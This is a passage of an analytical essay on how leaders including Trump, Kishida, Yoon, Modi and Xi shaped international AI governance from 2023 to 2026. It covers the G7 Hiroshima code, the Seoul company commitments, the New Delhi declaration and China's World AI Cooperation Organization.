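Americans are much more anxious about AI than the president is in his speeches. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, half of adults were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Gallup reported the same month that 80 percent, including large majorities in both parties, wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In an NBC News poll of March 2026, a majority of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

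In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years. Republicans controlled both houses, so Trump was losing on this subject among his own allies. In December he signed an executive order against state AI laws instead.

None of this proves that Americans want international rules. Many Republican voters fear AI but are equally suspicious of the United Nations. Some of the senators who defended state laws did so because they wanted decisions made closer to home. A country's win-set for foreign agreements is therefore narrower than its support for regulation suggests, and polls about AI in general will overstate it.

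Even so, the win-set was almost certainly wide enough for the Paris statement. On the opening section's scale from no rules (0) to verified limits (10), the statement would score barely above 0. It needed no Senate vote, and joining the more alarming Bletchley Declaration had done Biden no visible political harm. Some of Trump's supporters would have disliked the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", but few would have deserted him over them. By refusing to sign, Trump acted as a hawk in Moravcsik's sense. The same applies to the vote against the scientific panel and to the Paris Call, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed.

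A binding treaty needs sixty-seven votes in the Senate, and Republicans held fifty-three of the hundred seats, so Trump's party could have blocked one even if he had favoured it. When he rejected a "globalist scheme" in New York, he was refusing something the United States would probably not have ratified. On that point he was closer to an agent of existing domestic constraints than to a hawk.

Trump also had little to gain in votes. He gave the speech six weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November, when most voters were worried about the technology he was praising, and the constitution bars him from another term. He was more likely motivated by conviction and by the wishes of the technology investors who had joined his coalition in 2024. Those investors disagree with many of his populist supporters about domestic AI policy, where the populists want to protect workers and children.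 Opposing a global regulator is one of the few positions both groups can share.

### Trump, his party and his first term

Kamala Harris, who narrowly lost to Trump in 2024, would almost certainly have acted differently. She represented the United States at Bletchley, and in March 2024 the administration in which she served led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The resolution, which the Assembly adopted without a vote, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems that would serve sustainable development. American power and the interests of American companies were much the same eleven months later in Paris, so they cannot explain, as the change of government can, why the United States went from writing such language to refusing it.

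It is unclear how much of this depended on Trump personally. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they accused of imposing left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump's main rivals for the nomination were Nikki Haley and Ron DeSantis. Haley, as his ambassador to the UN, had announced the American withdrawal from its Human Rights Council. DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has since proposed strict AI rules for his state but has shown no enthusiasm for global ones. Either of them would probably have objected to a larger UN role in AI, voted against the panel and preferred a partnership like Pax Silica among friendly countries. Both would have objected less to a text on security alone.

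In 2019 the first Trump administration accepted much of the vocabulary that the United States refused in 2025, which makes it harder to attribute the refusals to a fixed position held by Trump or the Republican Party. That May, the United States endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The first principle is "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being". Kratsios, already a White House technology adviser, went to Paris to support the principles. A year later the administration joined the Global Partnership on AI, which Kratsios presented as a way for democracies to counter China.

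The forum explains some of the difference, because the OECD does not include China and American officials had helped to write its principles. The rest probably comes from changes in the Republican Party and in AI. In 2019 few Republican voters had an opinion about AI, much less money was at stake, and the administration was not yet removing the word "inclusive" from its own documents. Trump distrusted the UN and climate agreements in both terms, so that distrust alone cannot explain why he signed in his first term and refused in his second.

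Trump's personal contribution is easier to see in how his administration opposed the language than in how it voted. Another Republican president could have declined the Paris statement with a short note about sovereignty, as Britain did with one about security. Such a president would have been less likely to call the dangers a hoax while the heads of the leading companies were asking governments to act on them, or to threaten one of those executives by name. Such remarks make it harder for American officials to negotiate even the limited arrangements that the Action Plan allows.

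Vance, who delivered the first refusal, is among the obvious candidates to succeed Trump. Governments tempted to wait until Trump leaves office in January 2029 may therefore face the same opposition afterward.

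## Three Asian hosts: Kishida, Yoon and Modi

Fumio Kishida, Japan's prime minister from October 2021 to October 2024, began the work on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which the group's leaders did not mention at Évian. He started in May 2023, a few weeks before Sunak announced his summit. Two other Asian leaders later hosted AI summits: President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea in May 2024 and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India in February 2026. Kishida had a majority in parliament but was losing public support, Yoon's party had just lost a parliamentary election heavily, and Modi was in his twelfth year in office. All three leaders got their agreements because no vote at home was needed, but the agreements have fared very differently since.

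### Kishida's use of the G7

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and hosted the leaders' summit in Hiroshima, Kishida's home constituency. Inquirer's *Japan PM Kishida Says G7 Summit Will Discuss ChatGPT* (2023) reported that in April, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, Kishida told Kyodo News that "International rules need to be created". In the week of the summit, he said he wanted to drive a "Hiroshima AI Process". Asia News Network's *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima* reported that he expected AI to raise productivity in a country short of workers, though he also mentioned deepfakes and leaks of private data.

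On 20 May the leaders told their ministers to set up the process and to discuss generative AI by the end of the year. They suggested governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation as topics in their communiqué, which is partly reprinted in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023).

The G7 suited Japan's position. No Japanese company was among the leading developers, so Kishida had little industrial leverage, but as chair he could set the agenda and a deadline. The group included the United States, where most of the leading companies were, and the European Union took part while it was writing its own AI law. Both could accept a voluntary code without changing their domestic plans, and Japan preferred guidelines to legislation. China's absence made agreement easier than it would be at Bletchley, but it also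 meant that the code did not cover Chinese companies.

Kishida had few votes to gain from AI diplomacy. His ratings rose briefly around the summit, but the visit by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, got far more attention than AI. By December a scandal over party funds had pushed his approval below 20 percent in some polls.

Japanese officials had begun work on AI diplomacy before Kishida did. The G7's digital ministers discussed generative AI in April, and the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper obtained mid-April drafts in which the governments aimed for consistent AI rules. Asia News Network (2023) reported that the ministers considered calling for AI models to be evaluated under common standards, but left this out. Kishida's officials therefore knew roughly how far the other governments would go before he announced the Hiroshima AI Process.

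Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, dates the effort even earlier, to 2016. Takaichi (2026) recalled in *Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan* that she proposed principles for AI development to her G7 counterparts that year, as minister of internal affairs and communications. She has an interest in claiming credit, but G20 leaders did endorse a set of AI principles at Osaka in 2019, when Shinzo Abe was host.

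Takaichi ran against Kishida for the party leadership in 2021. If she had won, she would very likely have put AI on the G7's agenda in 2023. Kishida's own contribution was to move AI from the ministers' agenda to the leaders' and give it an end-of-year deadline, when no other head of government had organised talks on generative AI.

### The code and the questionnaire

The G7 leaders published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The code turns the principles into instructions for organisations that develop advanced AI. They should test for dangers before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their models against theft, help users recognise AI-generated content, and respect personal data and copyright. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted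 the code's heavy emphasis on risk, including the risk that models might copy themselves. In December the G7 added principles for everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI.

Kishida then looked for supporters outside the G7. Japan chaired the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in May 2024, and he used it to launch a Friends Group of governments that support the process. Forty-nine countries and regions joined at the start, as he announced in his speech there (*Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*). Three months later he said he would not seek another term as party leader, and he left office on 1 October.

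By then Italy had taken over the G7 presidency, and at Trento in March 2024 the ministers had committed to putting the code into practice. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes how Italy then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code's application. The OECD opened its reporting scheme on 7 February 2025, four months after Kishida left office.

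Participating organisations answer standard questions about how they manage the risks of their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers, which lets outsiders compare companies. Participation is voluntary, and companies that stay away face no penalty. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists 25 reports from the first round. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, gave the same number on 4 May 2026, so the scheme had stopped growing.

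On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. The new questionnaire is simpler and has separate questions for those who build models, those who build applications on them and those who only use them. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. More than fifty organisations promised to complete it, according to a list the OECD (2026) published the next day. The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta.

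Wider participation may save the scheme, but it also changes its purpose. The G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced systems, and a report from a school gives no information about those systems. In response to criticism, the revision was to include some proposals from a study by Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology on improving the quality of the reports. The OECD asked for submissions by 1 September for its next review.

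The Friends Group had also grown, to 66 countries and regions by March 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026) reported that Takaichi announced the group's second in-person meeting in a video message to the New Delhi summit. Only 34 members came to Tokyo, and nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The attendees agreed on a plan of voluntary actions for the coming year, and the World Bank, a co-host, announced an academy to train officials in poorer countries.

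### Yoon after the April election

On 10 April 2024, six weeks before the summit South Korea had agreed at Bletchley to co-host, Yoon's People Power Party and its allied list won only 108 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. The main opposition party and its allied list won 175. Yoon's approval rating fell to the low twenties, and he could expect to pass almost no legislation in the remaining three years of his single term.

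Sunak, the co-host, was politically no stronger than Yoon. He joined Yoon by video on 21 May 2024 to chair the leaders' session. The next day, while ministers were meeting in Seoul, Sunak called the election that removed him from office.

Yoon had wanted a part in making digital rules for some time. He gave speeches on the subject in New York in 2022 and Paris in 2023, and his government published a Digital Bill of Rights in September 2023. He also wanted South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, and the day before the parliamentary election he promised 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI and chips by 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that AI chips need, and the internet company Naver trains its own language models. A summit only about AI's dangers would not have suited South Korea, and Yoon's officials gave innovation and inclusion as much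 prominence as safety.

Ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration at the leaders' session. Kishida took part and, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called the summit and his own process complementary. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union then signed a longer ministerial statement. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign, although it had joined the United States in the agreement Sunak won at the previous summit.

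The ministers agreed to work on thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. Their examples of such risks included a model evading human oversight or helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but its statement contains none.

### What sixteen companies promised

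Sixteen companies signed the most specific text to come out of Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, Naver, two firms from the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later. Each promised to assess the severe risks of its models, define the point at which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep them below that point. If it could not keep a model's risks below that point, it would not develop or release the model. Each was to publish a framework setting this out by the Paris summit.

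This was more than companies had accepted at Bletchley, where they had only recognised the importance of testing. It had a deadline, and anyone could see whether a company had met it. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published such frameworks before the summit, so the three most important developers were promising to continue what they were already doing. Companies such as Meta and Samsung, which had nothing comparable, were committing to more.

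Yoon probably had little to do with the wording. British officials had been asking companies for their safety policies since before Bletchley, and a British institute was already testing models. South Korea mainly contributed by bringing in its own companies and holding the meeting on schedule.

In Seoul the leaders also agreed that their countries' safety institutes should cooperate. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. South Korea opened its own institute the same month, as Yoon had announced at the summit.

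On 3 December Yoon declared martial law. Lawmakers forced him to lift it within hours, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Twelve days later the Assembly passed a framework law on AI with the votes of both main parties. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, won the election in June. The AI law took effect in January 2026.

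South Korean policy hardly changed during this period. The country signed the Paris statement while Yoon was suspended and endorsed the New Delhi declaration under Lee. Lee is the obvious comparison for Yoon, because he lost to Yoon in 2022 by less than one percentage point. As president, Lee has made investment in AI a central policy. He would probably have accepted Britain's invitation too and chosen much the same themes, because they followed from South Korea's industries. Yoon was unusually close to Washington and Tokyo, which may have made the guest list for the leaders' session easier to settle, but little, if anything, in the Seoul texts seems to have depended on him.

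### Modi's summit

The New Delhi summit focused on impact, meaning what AI could do for people in countries that do not build it, whereas earlier summits had focused on safety and action. Modi had set out the goals in Paris the year before, while co-chairing Macron's summit. About 300,000 people came, because his government opened much of the event to the public. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) called it more of a trade show than a policy conference.

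In his speech (narendramodi.in, *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI*, 2026), Modi said that some people see fear in AI but India sees fortune. He asked for AI to be a tool of inclusion, especially in the Global South. He wanted developers to share their code openly, and he criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret. He also called for global standards, including labels showing whether a picture or text came from AI, similar to nutrition labels on food.

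The declaration includes very little of this. It favours affordable access to computing and other resources, wider use of AI, worker training and energy-efficient systems. It mentions open-source applications "where appropriate" and does not mention labels or secrecy. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, found that the word "inclusivity" was missing and that negotiators had renamed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of testing tools, the "Trusted AI Commons". DGA Group attributed the softening to outside pressure without naming a country.

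Diplomats settled the wording before Modi and his guests met at the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft sent to European officials on 10 February, nine days before Modi spoke. It differs from the final version only in small corrections, and "Trusted" had already replaced "Safety".

### Who endorsed it

The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists 90 countries as endorsers, including the United States, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. News reports give lower figures because they came out earlier. India delayed the release by a day to collect more names, and on 21 February the total was 86 countries and two organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Three days later,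 IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined.

The list includes Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. China is also on it, although few Chinese delegates came to the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. Nigeria and South Africa both signed in Paris but are missing from this list, which is awkward for a host who meant to speak for poorer countries.

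Many governments could agree to the declaration because it committed them to very little. *AI Summitry*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, pointed out that the declaration creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about two pages. The signatories mostly "take note" of new platforms and guidelines instead of endorsing them.

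The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which Washington had refused to sign, included points that are missing from the later text.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | commitment reaffirmed | not mentioned |
| Human rights and gender equality | both named | neither named |
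| "Inclusive" and "sustainable" | in the title | neither word used |
| Concentrated markets | to be avoided | not mentioned |
| Safety | one short paragraph, recalling Bletchley and Seoul | the word is absent; "secure, trustworthy and robust" instead |
| Hiroshima process | named | not mentioned |
| National sovereignty | not mentioned | to be respected |
| United States | refused | endorsed |

India's negotiators had removed nearly everything that the Trump administration was known to dislike. The comparison with Paris suggests that the administration would endorse a multilateral text on AI if the text was weak enough. We cannot tell from it which item had been the obstacle in Paris, because they removed the UN bodies, the references to inclusion and the word "safety" together.

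### What the American delegation said

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, led the delegation. On 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In the speech (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026), he welcomed the move from safety to action to impact but suspected that it was mostly cosmetic. He complained that the UN's dialogue on AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

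Kratsios spent most of the speech promoting American AI. He said that no country could build the whole technology alone, and that real sovereignty meant owning the best available systems, which were American. He announced loans for poorer countries that buy American systems, a program to include local companies in American export packages, and a branch of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers. A declaration about spreading AI to more countries suited this policy.

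He also warned governments against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic". The United States then endorsed a declaration that imposed no duties on anyone. On the same Friday, Washington and New Delhi signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reported. India also joined Pax Silica that month. Refusing Modi's text would have embarrassed a government that Washington was courting, while endorsing it committed Washington to nothing. Brookings saw some openness to voluntary cooperation in the endorsement, which is fair as long as the cooperation stays this loose.

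### What the summit offered Modi at home

Modi was in the strongest position of the three hosts. His party had lost its outright majority in the 2024 general election and governed with allies, but it had since won several important state elections. He did not need the summit to survive politically, and nobody in India was likely to oppose a declaration on wider access to AI.

Modi used the summit to display India's national standing. ThePrint's *India can sell its vision* (2026) reported that posters of him lined New Delhi's roundabouts. The government's own magazine announced that the world had adopted the declaration. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), Apar Gupta argued that the aim was to present Modi as a global leader and turn that image into nationalist pride at home. Gupta directs the Internet Freedom Foundation, which often opposes the government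 over surveillance and censorship. His count of the programme supports part of his case. Government bodies helped organise about 40 percent of the 793 public events, and multinational companies and industry associations helped organise another 35 percent.

The summit also brought money. The Navhind Times' *India's AI moment now faces its real test* traced the format to Vibrant Gujarat, the investor summits that Modi started in 2003 as chief minister of Gujarat. Executives at those summits signed enormous provisional deals and posed for photographs. In New Delhi, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also posed with Modi, and many AI companies announced partnerships with Indian firms.

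The display did not go entirely to plan. Organisers evicted an Indian university from the exhibition for presenting a Chinese robot dog as its own invention, and road closures for official motorcades jammed the city. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) described the leading AI executives speaking to a hall more than half empty after security staff restricted entry. Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader, called the summit a "disorganised PR spectacle" in a post quoted in NewsDrum's *Rahul targets govt over Galgotias robodog row at AI summit* (2026). He was attacking the staging and the government's failure to use India's talent and data, not the scale of its ambitions for AI.

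A government led by Gandhi's Congress party would therefore probably have asked for the same things. Indian diplomats have argued for poorer countries' access to technology since long before Modi, and most of the governments that India wanted to attract cared more about access than about frontier risks. Modi was responsible for the event's scale, its Sanskrit vocabulary and its close identification with him. He also chose broad support over a stronger text. The Wire's *Paris AI Summit* reported that he had called for "governance and standards" in Paris, and he did so again in his New Delhi speech, but he accepted a declaration without them and gained the American endorsement that Macron had failed to get. Another Indian leader would have faced the same choice, but might have preferred a stronger declaration with fewer endorsements.

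### What lasts after the host has gone

Of the three initiatives, Kishida's has kept closest to its original subject. Its advantage is that permanent staff run it. OECD officials collect the reports whoever chairs the G7, and the Japanese ministry that prepared the first drafts looks after the Friends Group. The OECD invites companies to update their reports every year, so the work continues without any leader having to revive it. This is how the scheme could get a new version in May 2026 and no mention from the G7 leaders in June. Its weakness is that leaders can easily ignore a process that does not need them, and companies do not have to report.

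The companies that signed the Seoul commitments named no body to receive or judge their frameworks, so nobody was in charge of the commitments once the deadline had passed. The practice survived because lawmakers and regulators took it up. The European Union's code of practice of July 2025 and a Californian law of the same year both call for developers of the most capable models to write frameworks much like those promised in Seoul, and in California this is a legal duty. The members of the network of safety institutes, by contrast, had salaried staff from the start. Trump's administration renamed the American institute, dropping "safety" from its title, but it was still convening the network in March 2026, according to Brookings.

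The summits themselves have lasted simply because there has always been a next host. Hosting brings a leader prestige and investors, so volunteers are easy to find, and Switzerland has offered to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027. But each host can change the agenda. In New Delhi, Sunak thanked South Korea, France and India for having "taken up the baton", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026). He briefly praised the testing of models, told his audience that the winners would be those who "adopt, adopt, adopt", and spent most of the speech on farming, health and schools.

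The UN's bodies have fixed terms rather than relying on volunteers. Tanner and colleagues reported that the scientific panel has a three-year mandate and that the dialogue among governments will meet in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate beyond that. Modi's declaration has neither arrangement. It names no secretariat for its new platforms and sets no deadline for reporting on them, so the platforms depend on continued funding from Indian ministries, and the Swiss are free to choose another theme.

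## Xi Jinping and the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's attempt to provide the treaty and permanent staff that the New Delhi summit had not produced five months earlier. The next day, President Xi Jinping promoted the organization in a speech opening the city's annual AI conference. Xi has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012 and is the only leader among these cases who never faces a competitive election.

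### A leader without an electorate

Xi still needs informal ratification at home from the party leadership, the ministries, the security services and the companies that build the models. Outsiders seldom see these groups disagree, but the groups may be divided over AI. *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (Chen, Hall and Baptista, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's best models in the same month that Xi offered open models to the world.

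Formal approval was easy because the standing committee of China's legislature hardly ever refuses what the party leadership sends it. The committee approved the agreement on 6 November, less than four months after the signing, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China was the first country to ratify.

Xi's promises are more credible in one respect because China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018. Other governments can expect him to be in office to support the organisation for years, which they could not expect of Sunak and cannot now expect of Macron. But Xi cannot win concessions, as American negotiators do, by warning that his legislature will reject the text.

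Xi takes little political risk in promoting WAICO. He does not depend on voters, and he faces no public opposition like the Conservatives who attacked Sunak for inviting China to Bletchley. He mainly risks his prestige, since he announced the organisation and would be embarrassed if few countries joined. That is a smaller risk than most elected leaders run, and he can manage it by holding the ceremony only once enough governments have agreed to come.

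### From an initiative to a treaty

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing in October 2023, two weeks before China took part in the Bletchley summit. The initiative was a statement of Chinese policy that no other government had to sign. It called for AI to stay under human control and for developing countries to have a larger say, and it objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' progress. It also supported discussions within the United Nations framework on an international institution to govern AI.

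China first pursued these aims inside the UN. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. Reuters' *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* reported that the Trump administration had published its plan to sell more American AI to allies three days earlier. Xi took up the proposal himself on 1 November at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, where Trump skipped the leaders' session. In June 2026, officials presenting a government white paper on global governance said China was stepping up preparations for the organisation, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*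 (2026).

| Date | Step | Who acted for China | Signatories to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi | none |
| July 2025 | proposal of an organisation | Li Qiang | none |
| November 2025 | appeal to APEC leaders | Xi | none |
| 16 July 2026 | signing ceremony | Wang Yi, foreign minister | 29 |
| 30 and 31 July 2026 | further signings | Liu Bin, assistant foreign minister | 37 |
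| 6 November 2026 | Chinese ratification | standing committee of the legislature | 38 |

### Who joined

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the first 29 signatories. Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela also signed. Most governments sent ministers or officials, not their leaders. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister of public management. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight that followed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

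No Western government joined. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised also said there were few African members, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counted ten African countries among the first 29. Ten is about a third of the founders but less than a fifth of Africa's governments, so African membership can reasonably be called either high or low.

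Many governments were interested enough to attend the conference but did not sign. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent officials. WAICO's 38 members are also far fewer than the roughly 140 governments that backed China's UN resolution two years earlier. But joining WAICO is a much bigger commitment than co-sponsoring a resolution, because members must ratify a treaty and be seen to join a Chinese-led body.

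American officials preferred a comparison with the Pax Silica statement of June, which had 35 signatories, including the United States. A person familiar with the American position told Chen and colleagues that Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups. The American text is a declaration and the Chinese one is a treaty, so the two totals reflect different degrees of commitment.

### Training first, safety in general terms

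The founding agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It also covers how the organisation takes decisions and admits members. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

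According to a report by China's state news agency, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), the organisation will give priority to capacity-building through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's existing goals for digital technology and development. According to the same report, membership will not unnecessarily constrain any country's AI or stop that country from working with others.

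None of WAICO's planned work is on safety. The published descriptions include no common tests, no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no duty to report accidents. WAICO has a firmer legal form than any of the summit declarations, but it would score close to 0 on the opening section's scale of AI rules. Governments that would never accept binding limits could easily join it.

In his speech of 17 July, Xi called for early-warning and emergency-response systems, and for precautions against AI that escapes human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments by five specialists, that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised the same fear in January, but about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Chinese leaders used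 to leave safety to the end of their speeches, but that Xi raised it earlier.

Lu attributed the change largely to the progress of Chinese models rather than to Xi himself. In Lu's account, while those models lagged, officials thought it enough to regulate how people used them. Once the models came close to the best American ones, China had to deal with the dangers of the models themselves, and it had to address others' concerns if it wanted to lead. Arcesati was less sure that Xi shares the fears of AI safety researchers. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, used "human control" to mean preserving people's judgement and power as AI spreads.

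Xi gave much more weight to access. He warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and offered training and cooperation centres to the African Union, Latin America, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the BRICS group of emerging economies. WYSU's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reported that he also said no single nation should dominate AI and complained about the "overstretching" of national security. He did not mention the United States, but he was plainly referring to its controls on chip exports.

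### What Xi's involvement added

No government is known to have committed itself in the three months between Li's proposal and Xi's appeal in Gyeongju. Within nine months of that appeal, 29 had signed. Much of this difference would probably have appeared even if Xi had not made the appeal, because governments need months to negotiate a treaty and few would have signed in the first three months whoever was promoting it. Xi was also involved before Gyeongju. He had launched the 2023 initiative, and a Chinese premier does not propose a world organisation without the president's approval.

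The International Organization for Mediation, another Chinese project, is a better comparison. In May 2025, 33 countries signed its founding convention in Hong Kong. Wang Yi led that ceremony too, and Xi did not attend. China's diplomats could evidently collect about thirty signatures for a new body without a speech by Xi.

Eight more countries signed WAICO's agreement within two weeks of Xi's speech, but only one more signed in the following three months. The speech may have persuaded some of the eight, but their governments may equally have just needed a little longer to authorise signing.

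His involvement probably did more to raise the conference's profile. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan and the Thai prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, all came to Shanghai. It was also Xi's first in-person appearance at the conference, which began in 2018. Chinese ministries and companies take their priorities from such signals, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected his speech to lead to stricter testing of models before release. If she is right, the speech will affect Chinese regulation more than WAICO's membership.

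It is harder to say whether another Chinese leader would have done the same, because no rival like Harris or Lee came publicly close to taking Xi's place. His predecessor, Hu Jintao, left office before AI mattered to diplomacy. China has sought a larger role in international organisations under several leaders, and it helped to found the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2001. Most plausible alternatives to Xi would therefore have wanted a Chinese-led forum on AI, but it is unclear whether they would have given it a treaty and a headquarters.

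### A fair offer or a bid for influence

Chinese officials present WAICO as an answer to the exclusion of poorer countries. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper 经济日报, argued that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance and that existing arrangements are fragmented. The first complaint is fair, given who belongs to the G7 and who took part in the Bletchley session on testing. China was also offering the capacity-building help that governments had requested in the UN's consultations. The second complaint is hard to reconcile with founding another organisation.

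China also stands to gain from the offer. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models and adopts compatible standards will find it expensive to switch later. Schaefer saw WAICO as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology, and as a bet that governments priced out of the best American models would find a Shanghai-based body attractive. She noted that China's earlier technology governance organisations had not done especially well, and she wanted to see a wider range of members before she believed in this one.

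The timing supports her reading. Li spoke three days after Washington published its export plan, Xi spoke at APEC in Trump's absence, and the signing came a month after the American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. On the day of Xi's speech, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful model that anyone can download. American withdrawal gave China an opportunity, but it does not explain the policy's origin. Xi launched his initiative in 2023, when the Biden administration was active in AI diplomacy and was also tightening its controls on chips.

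There is little evidence about what Xi himself believes. Sunak has given long interviews about his motives and Trump posts his opinions online, but Xi's speeches are official documents that many people help to write. Arcesati noted that Xi's fullest remarks on AI had previously come in closed study sessions of the Politburo, the party's leading body, and that outsiders saw only summaries. No adviser has publicly explained why Xi took up WAICO.

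Generosity and the pursuit of influence have so far mostly led China to the same actions, so its motives can only be judged by what it does when the two conflict. Giving away good models, for example, both helps poorer countries and spreads Chinese technology. If China now keeps its best models at home while asking WAICO's members to adopt its standards, the claim of generosity will be hard to maintain. If it helps members build systems that do not depend on Chinese suppliers, the pursuit of influence will explain less of its behavior. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, doubted that Beijing's respect for other cultures' AI would extend to Taiwan, which is developing its own language model to reduce its reliance on Chinese ones.

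The organisation has done little so far that could show whether Xi is acting as an entrepreneur or a spoiler. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the launch was more for show than a source of clear commitments, and one suggestion was that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Xinhua's reports on the signing and ratification mention no budget. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that when ratification was announced, a foreign ministry spokesman was still talking about getting the organisation into operation.

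### Does a rival forum help or harm the UN?

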